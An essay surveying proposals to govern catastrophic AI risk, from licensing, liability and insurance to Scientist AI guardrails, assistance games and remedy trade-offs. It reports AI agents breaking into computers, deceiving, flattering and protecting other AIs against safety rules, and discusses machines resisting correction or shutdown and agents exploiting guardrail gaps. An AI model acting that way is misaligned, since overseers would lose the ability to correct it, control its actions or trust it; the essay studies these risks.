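Suppose the regulator relied instead on imperfect reviewers, who approve 90 percent of safe models and 30 percent of dangerous ones. If 10 out of every 100 new models were dangerous, the reviewers would approve 81 safe models and 3 dangerous ones. About 3.6 percent of approved models would then be dangerous, down from 10 percent without review. To reduce that share to one in 100 million, the reviewers would have to be about 11 million times as likely to approve a safe model as a dangerous one. In this example,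 they are only three times as likely.

Regulators have sometimes resisted this kind of pressure. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the manufacturer hadn't shown that it was safe. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. But in aviation, Russell's favourite model, the Federal Aviation Administration left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. After the agency certified the plane, 346 people died in two crashes. Kelsey could ask for specific evidence that she knew how to interpret. An AI regulator would often lack that advantage, which makes Westover's prediction more plausible.

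Westover also objects that a rule about releasing models does nothing about the other dangers a company creates. Even if the company never released a dangerous model, thieves could steal its research discoveries and use them to build something harmful. Waiting to block each model until it looks dangerous may also be too late, because the block may work less well than expected. Russell's certificate would also fail to address dangers inside the company if developers needed it only for release. They could keep using an uncertified model to do AI research, and recursive self-improvement could continue.

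These objections help explain why the AI Futures Project prefers its cap on research compute, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is safe. Lifland would still let the government block models.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability doesn't require anyone to define a safe AI system in advance, which helps when the developer knows far more about its models than any official does. Amodei himself mentions the old argument that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. A developer that expects to pay for any harm its model causes has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

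The strength of that reason depends on the legal standard. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. This is difficult when the company's own engineers can't explain the model's behavior, and a company can escape liability by showing that its competitors were equally careless. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful, but the victim still has to prove that the AI caused the harm. That may be hard if, for example, thousands of agents from several companies were active on the same network.

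Aguirre wants strict liability only for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, the kind he most wants to prevent. The developer and the operator would both be liable, and a victim could recover the full amount from either. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Ordinary liability rules would apply to systems that are weak, narrow or passive. Companies could therefore reduce their legal exposure by leaving out one of the three properties, for example by selling a highly intelligent system that only designs proteins.

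Passive systems may be hard to separate from autonomous ones. Russell's 2023 testimony mentions Auto-GPT, a project in which outside programmers turned the chatbot model GPT-4 into an agent that could plan and act without waiting for a person. A developer could say that it had sold a passive tool and somebody else had made it autonomous. Letting the victim recover full damages from either party would help, but a court would first have to decide whether the exemption for passive systems still protected the developer.

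Bengio favours compulsory insurance, which operators of nuclear plants already need in many countries. An insurer would want to know how likely it was to pay out, and could charge a careless company more than a careful one. The company would have a motive to understate the risk, but the insurer would lose money if it accepted too low an estimate. If no insurer offered cover the company could afford, the company couldn't legally operate, so the requirement could work rather like a licence.

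Insurers normally base their prices on past claims, but there have been no AI catastrophes, so they would need the same science of risk assessment that regulators lack. Competition could also lead them to charge too little to cover a disaster they expect never to happen, especially if they assume the government would rescue them.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has $50 billion to pay victims, and a safety measure would lower the chance of an accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. The measure is worth 4 percent of the harm the accident would cause, and society should be willing to spend up to that much on it. But the company can expect to save at most $2 billion, which is 4 percent of the $50 billion it could pay.

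The last column of the table adds compulsory insurance that covers the first $200 billion of harm. The company pays anything above that from its own $50 billion. If the insurer knows the true risk and adds nothing for profit, the measure would cut the premium from $10 billion to $2 billion.

| Harm from an accident | Value of the safety measure to everyone | Value to the company | Value to the company with insurance |
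|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $500 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| $5 trillion | $200 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Human extinction | No meaningful figure | Nothing from liability | Nothing from liability |

The threat of a lawsuit gives the company the right incentive to prevent the $20 billion accident, but that threat stops growing once the damage exceeds $50 billion. An uninsured company that thinks only about money would refuse to spend $5 billion on the safety measure, even to prevent an accident that costs the world $5 trillion. Insurance changes that decision, but insurance coverage is also limited.

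A developer may be able to pay less for harm than its stock-market value suggests. It might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars the day before a disaster, but much of that value depends on future sales that the disaster would wipe out. Its shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they wouldn't have to cover the remaining damages.

The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 left the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, owing more compensation than it could pay. Japanese law made the company strictly liable without any upper limit and required it to have 120 billion yen of financial cover. The compensation has since exceeded 10 trillion yen, more than eighty times that amount. The government had to put in public money and took control of the company.

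The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed increasing the damages for small accidents that could easily have been much worse. The attack on Hugging Face did minimal economic damage, so ordinary damages would hardly affect OpenAI. But if a court found that similar behaviour had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, it could add $1 billion to the award. The company would then pay some of the cost of a catastrophe before one happened. But the court would need to estimate that chance, and its experts would probably disagree as much as a regulator's would.

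Liability doesn't deter anyone from causing extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or collect damages. Executives who accept the risk of dying themselves are also unlikely to worry about damages. Liability can still reduce the risk indirectly, since some of the security that prevents an ordinary break-in also makes it harder for a much more dangerous system to escape. But precautions that only help prevent extinction would not reduce what the company has to pay in court.

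A government can use both kinds of rule. Under Anthropic's framework, a company that followed all the federal requirements could still be held liable under state law, and its compliance wouldn't even create a presumption in its favour. It would therefore have a reason to keep looking for dangers after its model had passed every test.

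## Who wants a different kind of AI built instead?

Licensing and liability give developers reasons to make AI safe, but not a method for doing it. Several of the scientists who warn of catastrophe doubt that the usual way of building AI can produce a safe superintelligence, so they want a different kind built. Bengio would build a system without goals of its own. Russell would make the system unsure what people want, Tegmark would keep it a tool, and Hinton would have it care about people as a mother cares about her baby.

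### A predictor with no goals

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. That September, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio suggested finding out why agents misbehave before deciding what to do about it. He and his colleagues blame two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that people approve of, which can teach it to flatter or deceive. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation might also explain "peer preservation", in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs even though this doesn't seem to help with its task.

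Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, is meant to be non-agentic: it would answer questions or make predictions without pursuing goals of its own in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would propose theories to explain its data and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Its probabilities should be calibrated, so that about 70 percent of the statements it rates 70 percent likely turn out to be true.

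The system would still learn from human writing, but software would first separate claims from facts. Measurements, computer calculations and proofs would enter the data as facts. Suppose a stockbroker writes that a share is a bargain. An ordinary language model learns to write sentences like the broker's. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes recording only that this broker wrote this sentence on this date. The system would then have to explain why. Perhaps the share is a bargain, or perhaps the broker earns a commission. Say the system starts with a 20 percent chance that the share is a bargain, and estimates that the broker would write the sentence 90 percent of the time if it was and 60 percent of the time if it wasn't. The chance then rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or only about 27 percent.

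Developers must also never reward the system for what happens in the world after it answers. It would train on a fixed set of data, and nobody could choose between two versions by comparing their results in use. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Without it, a system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make its forecasts come true. A prediction that a bank will fail, for example, could cause a run that ruins it. The 2025 paper suggests asking the system what would happen if its forecast had no effect on the world.

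### Could a goal get in by accident?

This kind of training might still produce a system with a hidden goal by chance. Bengio and his colleagues reply that such a system could cause serious harm only by understating the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that few possible predictors would do that.

They turn this into a mathematical bound. They sort all possible predictors into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

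Those two numbers are invented for illustration, and the theorem doesn't supply real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because coordinated errors are rare, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards danger. *C* is probably harder to be confident about. A system that predicts people well has to model how they scheme, and a small change might be enough to direct that ability at a goal of its own. The 2025 paper's partial answer is that the system favours short theories. Each extra bit needed to describe a hidden agenda halves its starting probability, so ten bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. But if the change is small, describing it might not take many bits.

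The researchers list other gaps themselves. They say what the software that separates claims from facts must achieve, but haven't supplied an algorithm for it. Their proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the system, or several predictors interacting. They have only a partial solution to "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it has actually learned about the world. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, which summarizes a talk by Bengio, makes the more limited claim that people can trust the system when it is highly confident, and that it may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

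### Checking other AI systems

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, which would first serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would violate any plausible reading of the safety rules, and software would block the action if that chance was too high. For its own answers, Scientist AI would compare the risk of harm if it answered with the risk if it didn't. If the chance of harm was one in 1,000 without an answer and one in 100 with it, answering would raise the odds of harm about tenfold, and a guardrail that allowed at most a fivefold increase would withhold the answer.

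Checking actions one at a time isn't enough for a swarm of AI agents. If a guardrail allowed every action with less than a one in a million chance of causing harm, a swarm taking 10 million actions a day could still cause up to ten harmful events a day on average. Some actions are also harmless alone but dangerous together. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says Scientist AI would analyse an agent's history as well as its present actions, which should help with both problems.

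Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. LawZero therefore has to keep up with far richer companies, which makes money a serious difficulty. It started with about $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring essay from November 2026. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that Canada and Germany awarded it C$300 million (US$216 million) in September, though LawZero (2026) described the commitment as "up to" that amount. Even the full sum is less than a quarter of the $1 billion in annual research spending that Anthropic would use as one sign that a developer is big enough to regulate. Nvidia has also donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) plans to use to train and test core parts of the system at scale.

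Critics therefore worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Bengio's response is to work on a stopgap and the full design in parallel. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that LawZero planned to begin with open-source models, and the 2025 paper explains how to adapt existing language models into guardrails. But those models learned by imitating people, so the stopgap keeps one of the faults that Scientist AI is supposed to remove. By late 2026 LawZero had published its safety case and proposed experiments to test the assumptions. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

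### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell would let a machine act, but change its goal. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy people's preferences, rather than a fixed objective set by its developers. It would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from how people behave. Researchers call this set-up an assistance game, because the person and the machine share a goal but only the person knows what it is.

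Suppose an AI assistant is thinking of selling its user's old car. It believes there is a 70 percent chance that the sale would gain her 10 points and a 30 percent chance that it would lose her 20, because the car belonged to her father. Selling at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, and the user allows only a sale that is good for her, the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. An assistant that cares only about the user's preferences therefore has a reason to ask. It also has a reason to let her switch it off, since she would presumably do that only if it was about to do something she didn't want.

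The reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident, especially if people make mistakes. In the last column, the user gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time.

| What the assistant believes | Sell at once | Do nothing | Ask a user who never errs | Ask a user who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance the sale is good | 1 | 0 | 7 | 6.35 |
| 99% chance the sale is good | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

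An assistant that is 99 percent sure does better by selling without asking, unless the user errs less than about 2 percent of the time. That is fine if the assistant is right, but if it has confidently misunderstood her, it will ignore her when she most needs to stop it. Yudkowsky argues that once a machine has learned all it expects to learn from people, it has no further reason to obey them, a version of this problem that he calls fully updated deference. Russell wants designers to make sure that the machine never rules out a preference that people might have. That leaves some doubt, but the second row shows that a little doubt may not be enough.

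The approach has worked on a small scale. In 2025 Russell and other Berkeley researchers trained an assistant to help people build structures in the computer game Minecraft, without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures each person wanted to build. People needed fewer actions of their own to finish with its help. Learning what people want from life is much harder than learning what they want to build in a game, and 8 billion people want different things.

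### Tools and mothers

Tegmark thinks people can get most of what they want from AI without building superintelligence. In an October 2024 essay, he argued for "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a good example. It has been very useful to biologists and hasn't raised fears of an AI takeover. Unlike Bengio and Russell, Tegmark doesn't ask for a new way of training AI, so his technical claim is easier to accept than theirs. It is less clear that a set of tools could do everything people hope for from superintelligence.

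Hinton assumes the opposite, that people will build superintelligence and won't be able to dominate it. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He wants developers to build something like a mother's instincts into AI. He had warned that a capable system will resist anything that gets in the way of its goals, but here that tendency would help. A mother who loves her child doesn't want anyone to remove that love, because the child might then die, and a caring superintelligence should likewise want to stay caring.

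Hinton and Bengio have signed many of the same letters, but they want nearly opposite kinds of AI. Hinton wants an AI that has a strong goal of its own, the welfare of people, and great power to pursue it. Bengio wants one that has no goals of its own, though it too could become extremely intelligent.

Hinton admits he doesn't know how to give an AI these instincts. Evolution took millions of years to produce them in mothers, and they sometimes fail. LeCun, who rejects the warnings, said the idea was a simplified version of his own proposal to hardwire AI with objectives such as submission to humans and empathy. But submission and a mother's care can conflict. A loving mother takes scissors away from a toddler even if he objects, whereas Russell's machine is supposed to leave the final decision to people while it is unsure what they want. People might be safe and happy under Hinton's superintelligence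 but have lost control of it.

### From predictor to agent

A short program could turn Scientist AI into an agent. It could, for example, list 1,000 plans for making a million dollars, ask the predictor how likely each is to work, carry out the best one and feed the results into the next round of questions. If the plan most likely to work is fraud, the program will choose it, even though the predictor has no goals and has answered every question honestly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and said that preventing it would take security measures and laws as well as technical guardrails.

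Bengio himself wants to build agents from the predictor. In the near term, he would use it as a filter on existing agents. Later, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group that interviewed him for its podcast, he wants to surround it with software that sends it different queries at each stage, so that together they work as a capable agent. The software would also use the predictor to estimate how likely each plan is to cause harm, and reject the dangerous ones. It would be ordinary code that people could read and check, unlike the inside of a neural network.

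This is a reasonable reply to the worry about accidents, though the mathematical safety case doesn't cover such agents. An agent that searches through many plans is also likely to find the ones that the predictor misjudges. Suppose the predictor wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. An agent that considers 100,000 harmful plans would find about ten that get through, and might prefer them if breaking the rules makes its task easier. The 2025 paper recognises that a demanding goal can lead to unsafe loopholes, and suggests that the guardrail reject contradictory or extremely improbable scenarios.

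None of this helps against someone who deliberately deletes the question about harm. The obvious precaution is to keep the predictor on guarded servers and let outsiders use it only through software that always includes the question. LawZero would then have to protect the predictor's weights as carefully as any frontier AI company protects its own.

### Would companies choose the safer design?

Companies are building agents because their customers will pay for them. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that agents are where companies "can make the fast buck", and called the pressure to automate work "irresistible". The writer Gwern Branwen explained in 2016 why agents tend to displace tools. A tool has to wait for a person to decide what to do with each answer. If an AI takes one minute per step on a 100-step job, and a person takes five minutes to approve each step, the job takes ten hours with a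 tool and under two with an agent. Branwen also argued that agents can become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

Bengio can reply that an automatic guardrail works far faster than a person, and that an agent built around Scientist AI might be nearly as useful as an ordinary one. The 2025 paper argues that scientific research may not need agents. Scientist AI could suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, and people could carry them out. This arrangement would suit a cancer laboratory, where experiments take weeks anyway, better than a company that wants to automate its customer service.

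If the safer design does earn less, governments would have to act to get companies to use it, and the action needed depends on the design.

| Design | Technical claim | Policy it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Training can produce an accurate predictor with no goals of its own | Public funding to build it, and probably a rule that agents must have an independent guardrail |
| Assistance games | A machine can stay unsure enough about people's preferences to accept correction | A requirement to prove safety, which would push developers away from systems they can't explain |
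| Tool AI | Controllable tools can provide most of AI's benefits | A ban on AI that nobody can control |
| Maternal instincts | Developers can make a superintelligence care about people, and go on caring | Research funding, and a rule against releasing a superintelligence without such instincts |

Tegmark's design depends most on a ban, because AI tools already exist and companies are building agents anyway. He argues that the United States and China each have a selfish reason to forbid uncontrollable AI at home, since it would threaten their own governments first. Hinton thinks rival countries could cooperate more easily on making AI benevolent, because the methods for that may be largely separate from the methods for making it intelligent. Countries could then share what they learn about benevolence without giving away their lead.

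A safe design doesn't by itself stop other people from building unsafe ones, and Bengio doesn't claim it does. He told Fortune that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands", and told AFP that the world must govern AI through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards". He and his co-authors argued in 2025 that only global coordination can end the race, but that countries should find it easier to agree on rules if they can get many of AI's benefits safely.

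That hope is plausible but has a limit. Suppose two companies get 4 points each if both give up unsafe agents, but either could get 7 by breaking the agreement. A safe alternative that raised the 4 to 6 would make the agreement much easier to accept, but each company would still gain by cheating. The agreement would hold without enforcement only if the safe alternative raised the 4 above 7.

Bengio and colleagues also concede that treaties can't eliminate the danger of a rogue superintelligence, and that people may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend against one. They would use Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can build such an agent, and how.

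## Why do they choose different remedies, and which remedies conflict?

How dangerous a scientist thinks AI is turns out to be a poor predictor of which remedy they will support. Amodei has put the chance of catastrophic harm at 25 percent, and Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Yet Hinton signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, while Amodei thinks even a pause is undesirable. Their estimates are for different events, which explains part of the disagreement, but most of it seems to come from other beliefs, such as how long it would take to make AI safe and what China would do in the meantime.

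### How hard is safety, and how much time is left?

Amodei and Lifland both want AI to slow down, but they disagree about how much work remains. Amodei wrote in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and he hopes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland answered for the AI Futures Project: "We do not think that we are just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. If Amodei is right, America might be able to slow down for long enough without losing its present lead over China, and without the agreement that Lifland considers necessary.

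Christiano is also pessimistic about alignment. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to *Paul Christiano*, the page for a podcast interview (Patel, 2026). But he hopes that AI systems will work out the solution themselves during the intelligence explosion. The overall odds could be good even if the odds for each approach are poor. If three approaches each had a 40 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78 percent if their failures were independent, but only 40 percent if they would all succeed or fail together. MIRI's researchers would presumably expect the approaches to fail together, because they think nobody understands the problem well enough.

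Views about timing don't reliably predict which remedy someone chooses either. Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants the laboratories to pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Häggström is similarly alarmed about the next year or so and wants companies to stop outright. Amodei expects that a swarm of agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months, and proposes a waiting period. A short deadline counts against remedies that take years to work, such as a new international agency or a new design for AI, but it doesn't settle whether to choose an emergency stop or a modest rule that companies could adopt next month.

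### China and the concentration of power

Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in one frontier model would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes so powerful that none of those count, he asks why we should assume the United States would still control it. This is a good objection, because the more powerful the AI is, the less a country gains from building it first if it then loses control of it.

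There is little evidence about whether China would keep an agreement. In September 2026 TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic". Amodei wants talks with China while "holding the line on export controls", so Chinese officials have some reason to see his plan as a way of keeping them behind. But objecting to an unequal deal doesn't show that China would cheat on one with equal terms.

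Christiano argues that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and that American laboratories would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models getting out of control. On this view, better security has to come before a slowdown, so it is one of the few measures that people who want to stay ahead of China and people who want to stop AI development should both favour.

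Fear of concentrated power also leads people to different remedies, depending on whom they distrust. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and named AI companies as the next tier of risk (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that Amodei shouldn't set the pace either, noting that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. MIRI's researchers would accept a great deal of government power to keep superintelligence out of private hands. Others fear the government more. One commenter on the strategy post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggested that the institutions needed for a pause would probably become a bureaucracy that stifles innovation and makes sensible decisions about AI harder.

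### What delay costs, and what to ask for

Amodei has a personal reason to weigh the harm of delaying AI. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. In his September essay, he said AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

Delaying advanced AI could lead to enough deaths to matter even to someone who takes extinction seriously. If AI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, a generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or 0.375 percent of the world's 8 billion people. If only people alive today count, a one-year delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points. A 20-year ban would have to lower it by more than 7.5 points. Someone who puts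 the total risk at 5 percent couldn't justify the ban on these terms, but might easily justify a short slowdown. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer delay.

People who agree on what would be best can still disagree about what to ask for. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them", and thought a backlash was inevitable. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, would rather persuade the public to put pressure on governments. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews held with 17 specialists in 2023 and early 2024, she accepted that this could make AI safety a partisan issue but thought the risk worth taking. She distrusts colleagues who expect to steer AI through back-room deals, and cited AI safety's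 part in the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The interviewer also asked what mistakes the field had made. Some named extreme views that put people off, or the call for a pause, while others named support for the leading AI companies. Three interviewees favoured slowing AI down and one explicitly opposed it. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample probably understates support for the strongest measures.

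Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which are separate claims that call for different responses. If he thought a pause was only infeasible, he could still say publicly that he would welcome one. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* makes a similar point about an international halt. A plan that is very unlikely to happen can still be good if it would work, yet many people are reluctant to endorse such a plan in public. Their reluctance makes some sense if asking for something so unlikely makes them less credible when they ask for something smaller.

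### What a survey of AI experts found

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) has the best evidence on why experts disagree about the danger itself. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics and 16 percent worked in industry. Only about ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

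Field asked people how well they knew eight technical concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated nine statements about AI from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. He also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

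The answers tended to fall into two patterns. Some people saw AI as "a controllable tool". They were more likely to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw it as "an uncontrollable agent" and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. These patterns don't show that experts form two separate groups, because the answers would also be correlated if opinions ran smoothly from one extreme to the other.

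| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
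| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

The 77 percent overlap with the 43 percent who think people overstate the risks, so the larger figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it appears. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. Someone who agreed with both might support safety research and oppose almost every remedy in dispute.

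Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. For example, 63 percent of respondents had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Hinton's warning that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. People who knew the concept better were less likely to think that we can always turn off a bad AI. But the correlation was only −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in those answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

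The reading passages were a more direct test, and they changed opinions very little. Russell's account of the alignment problem was received best, but Field found no significant effect from any passage. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so he could have detected only a large effect. A few pages may also be too little to change anyone's mind.

The survey can't tell us which remedies experts prefer. The nearest thing to a policy question was the one about when to build AGI:

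- 23 percent said as fast as possible.
- 28 percent said soon, but not as fast as possible.
- 42 percent said eventually, but not soon.
- 7 percent said never.

Russell wants a certificate, Lifland wants a pause and MIRI's researchers want a treaty, but all of them could choose "eventually, but not soon". Field also published the survey in January 2025, well before the incidents of 2026, so some of his respondents have probably changed their minds.

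### Are there two camps?

In October 2025 Tegmark proposed a different division, among people who already work on AI safety. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because its members think someone will build it anyway and want their own company or country to be first. Camp B says "don't race to superintelligence". Tegmark thought the Superintelligence Statement was a convenient way to tell the camps apart, because the laboratory heads who had signed the 2023 warning would not sign it.

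He also wrote that Camp A tends to support self-regulation by companies, while Camp B tends to support binding standards like those for medicines. This may have been fair at the time, but it does not fit Amodei now, who wants to keep building, as Camp A does, but also wants a federal law that could block a model's release or training.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply whose author is pessimistic about alignment, calls Tegmark's framing counterproductive because asking people which side they are on could push them into opposing a treaty they would otherwise support. Plan 1 is to get international coordination to stop the race, and Plan 2 is to make the outcome as good as possible if the race continues. The post says the plans are "not opposed to each other", since someone who thinks a treaty is unlikely can work on Plan 2 and still hope that Plan 1 succeeds. The author also thinks, without giving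 figures, that much more money goes to Plan 2, so even people who have more hope in Plan 2 may do more good by putting extra effort into Plan 1.

One commenter objected that the plans do compete, because someone who has given up on stopping the race will want the more careful developers to go faster. Both seem partly right. Alignment research that doesn't make models more capable helps under either plan. But if Plan 2 means building frontier models to stay ahead, each new model puts pressure on rivals and makes Plan 1 harder.

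Another commenter listed specific doubts that keep reasonable people from accepting the whole case for a halt: developers might be able to keep AI correctable as long as they don't make it too capable, a sudden jump in ability might be unlikely, and a long pause might become unstable. This list seems more useful than either pair of labels, because a person can hold some of the doubts without the others. Christiano, for instance, is hard to place in one camp, because he wants a pause in algorithmic progress but also hopes AI will solve alignment and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

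### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation shows how two people with the same estimate of the danger can reasonably choose different remedies. It has three inputs:

- *p* is the chance of catastrophe if work continues as it is.
- *r* is the share of that risk that a delay would remove, provided no reckless rival takes the lead.
- *q* is the chance that the delay lets a reckless rival take the lead.

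If a reckless rival would double the original risk, the chance of catastrophe after a delay is *p* × [(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) + 2*q*].

Two imaginary scientists, Anna and Tom, both put *p* at 20 percent. Anna thinks alignment will take many years, so a short slowdown would achieve little, and she expects China to keep a treaty that inspectors can check. Tom thinks a year or two of extra work would solve much of the problem, and he expects somebody to cheat on a ban.

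| Who | Remedy | Risk removed (*r*) | Chance a reckless rival leads (*q*) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Slowdown | 10% | 5% | 19.1% |
| Anna | Ban | 90% | 20% | 9.6% |
| Tom | Slowdown | 60% | 5% | 9.6% |
| Tom | Ban | 90% | 50% | 21% |

Anna chooses the ban and Tom the slowdown, and each expects their choice to cut the risk by about half. Tom thinks Anna's ban would be slightly more dangerous than doing nothing. Anna resembles Lifland and Tom resembles Amodei, though neither Lifland nor Amodei has given numbers like these.

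The first input, *p*, doesn't affect which remedy looks safer, because it multiplies every row. If Anna and Tom both put the danger at only 10 percent, all four results would halve and each would still choose the same remedy. So agreeing on the probability of doom would not bring them closer on policy.

The size of *p* does matter once we count the harm from delay. If *p* is 20 percent, Anna's ban lowers the risk by 10.4 percentage points, more than the 7.5 points needed to justify 20 years of lost medical progress in the earlier calculation. If *p* is 10 percent, the ban lowers the risk by 5.2 points, so she should look for a remedy with a shorter delay.

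Changing one belief at a time shows which arguments would persuade them. If Anna raised *q*, her figure for cheating, from 20 percent to Tom's 50 percent, she would switch to the slowdown. Tom is harder to persuade. If he adopted Anna's figure for cheating, he would rate the two remedies equally. If he changed only his estimate of how much risk a slowdown removes, to 10 percent, he would still narrowly prefer the slowdown. To make Tom clearly prefer the ban, its supporters would have to change his mind about both China and alignment.

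*q* is fixed in the model, but governments can change it. Better inspections make cheating harder, and the security that Christiano wants would make it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing. Spending money on either might narrow the disagreement between Anna and Tom more than another debate about extinction would.

People may also adopt beliefs that suit the remedy they already want. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes a type of person who wants status and then finds reasons why his or her own company must reach superintelligence first. Amodei's beliefs about China favour his company, as Karpf might point out, and campaigners for a ban have reputations to protect as well. These incentives are a reason to check everyone's beliefs carefully, but they don't show that any of those beliefs are wrong.

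### Which remedies can go together

The remedies conflict much less than you would expect from the arguments about them. In the table below, two remedies exclude each other only if nobody could carry out both, even at different times.

| Remedies | Relation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Compute monitoring, with a prohibition or with pacing | Support each other | Inspectors who can find and count chips can enforce either |
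| Waiting period and a cap on research compute | Support each other | The wait keeps new models out of research, and the cap limits what older ones can do |
| Red lines and licensing | Support each other | Crossing a red line gives a regulator a clear reason to withdraw a licence |
| Licensing and liability | Support each other | One applies before harm and the other after it, unless a licence protects its holder from lawsuits |
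| Non-agentic AI and pacing | Support each other | A slower pace gives Bengio's group time to catch up with the agents it wants to check |
| Embedded evaluators and a pause | Steps on one path | Companies need to know that their rivals have really stopped |
| Pause and prohibition | Steps on one path | A pause gives governments time to negotiate a treaty |
| Prohibition until safety is proved, and a licence to build superintelligence | Steps on one path | The first licence would end the ban |
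| Lasting prohibition and a licence to build superintelligence | Exclude each other | The licence permits exactly what the ban forbids |
| Tools only, and a superintelligence that cares for people | Exclude each other | Hinton's plan needs the kind of AI that Tegmark's would avoid |
| Pausing before a deal with China, and pausing only as part of one | Exclude each other | The United States has to choose which comes first |
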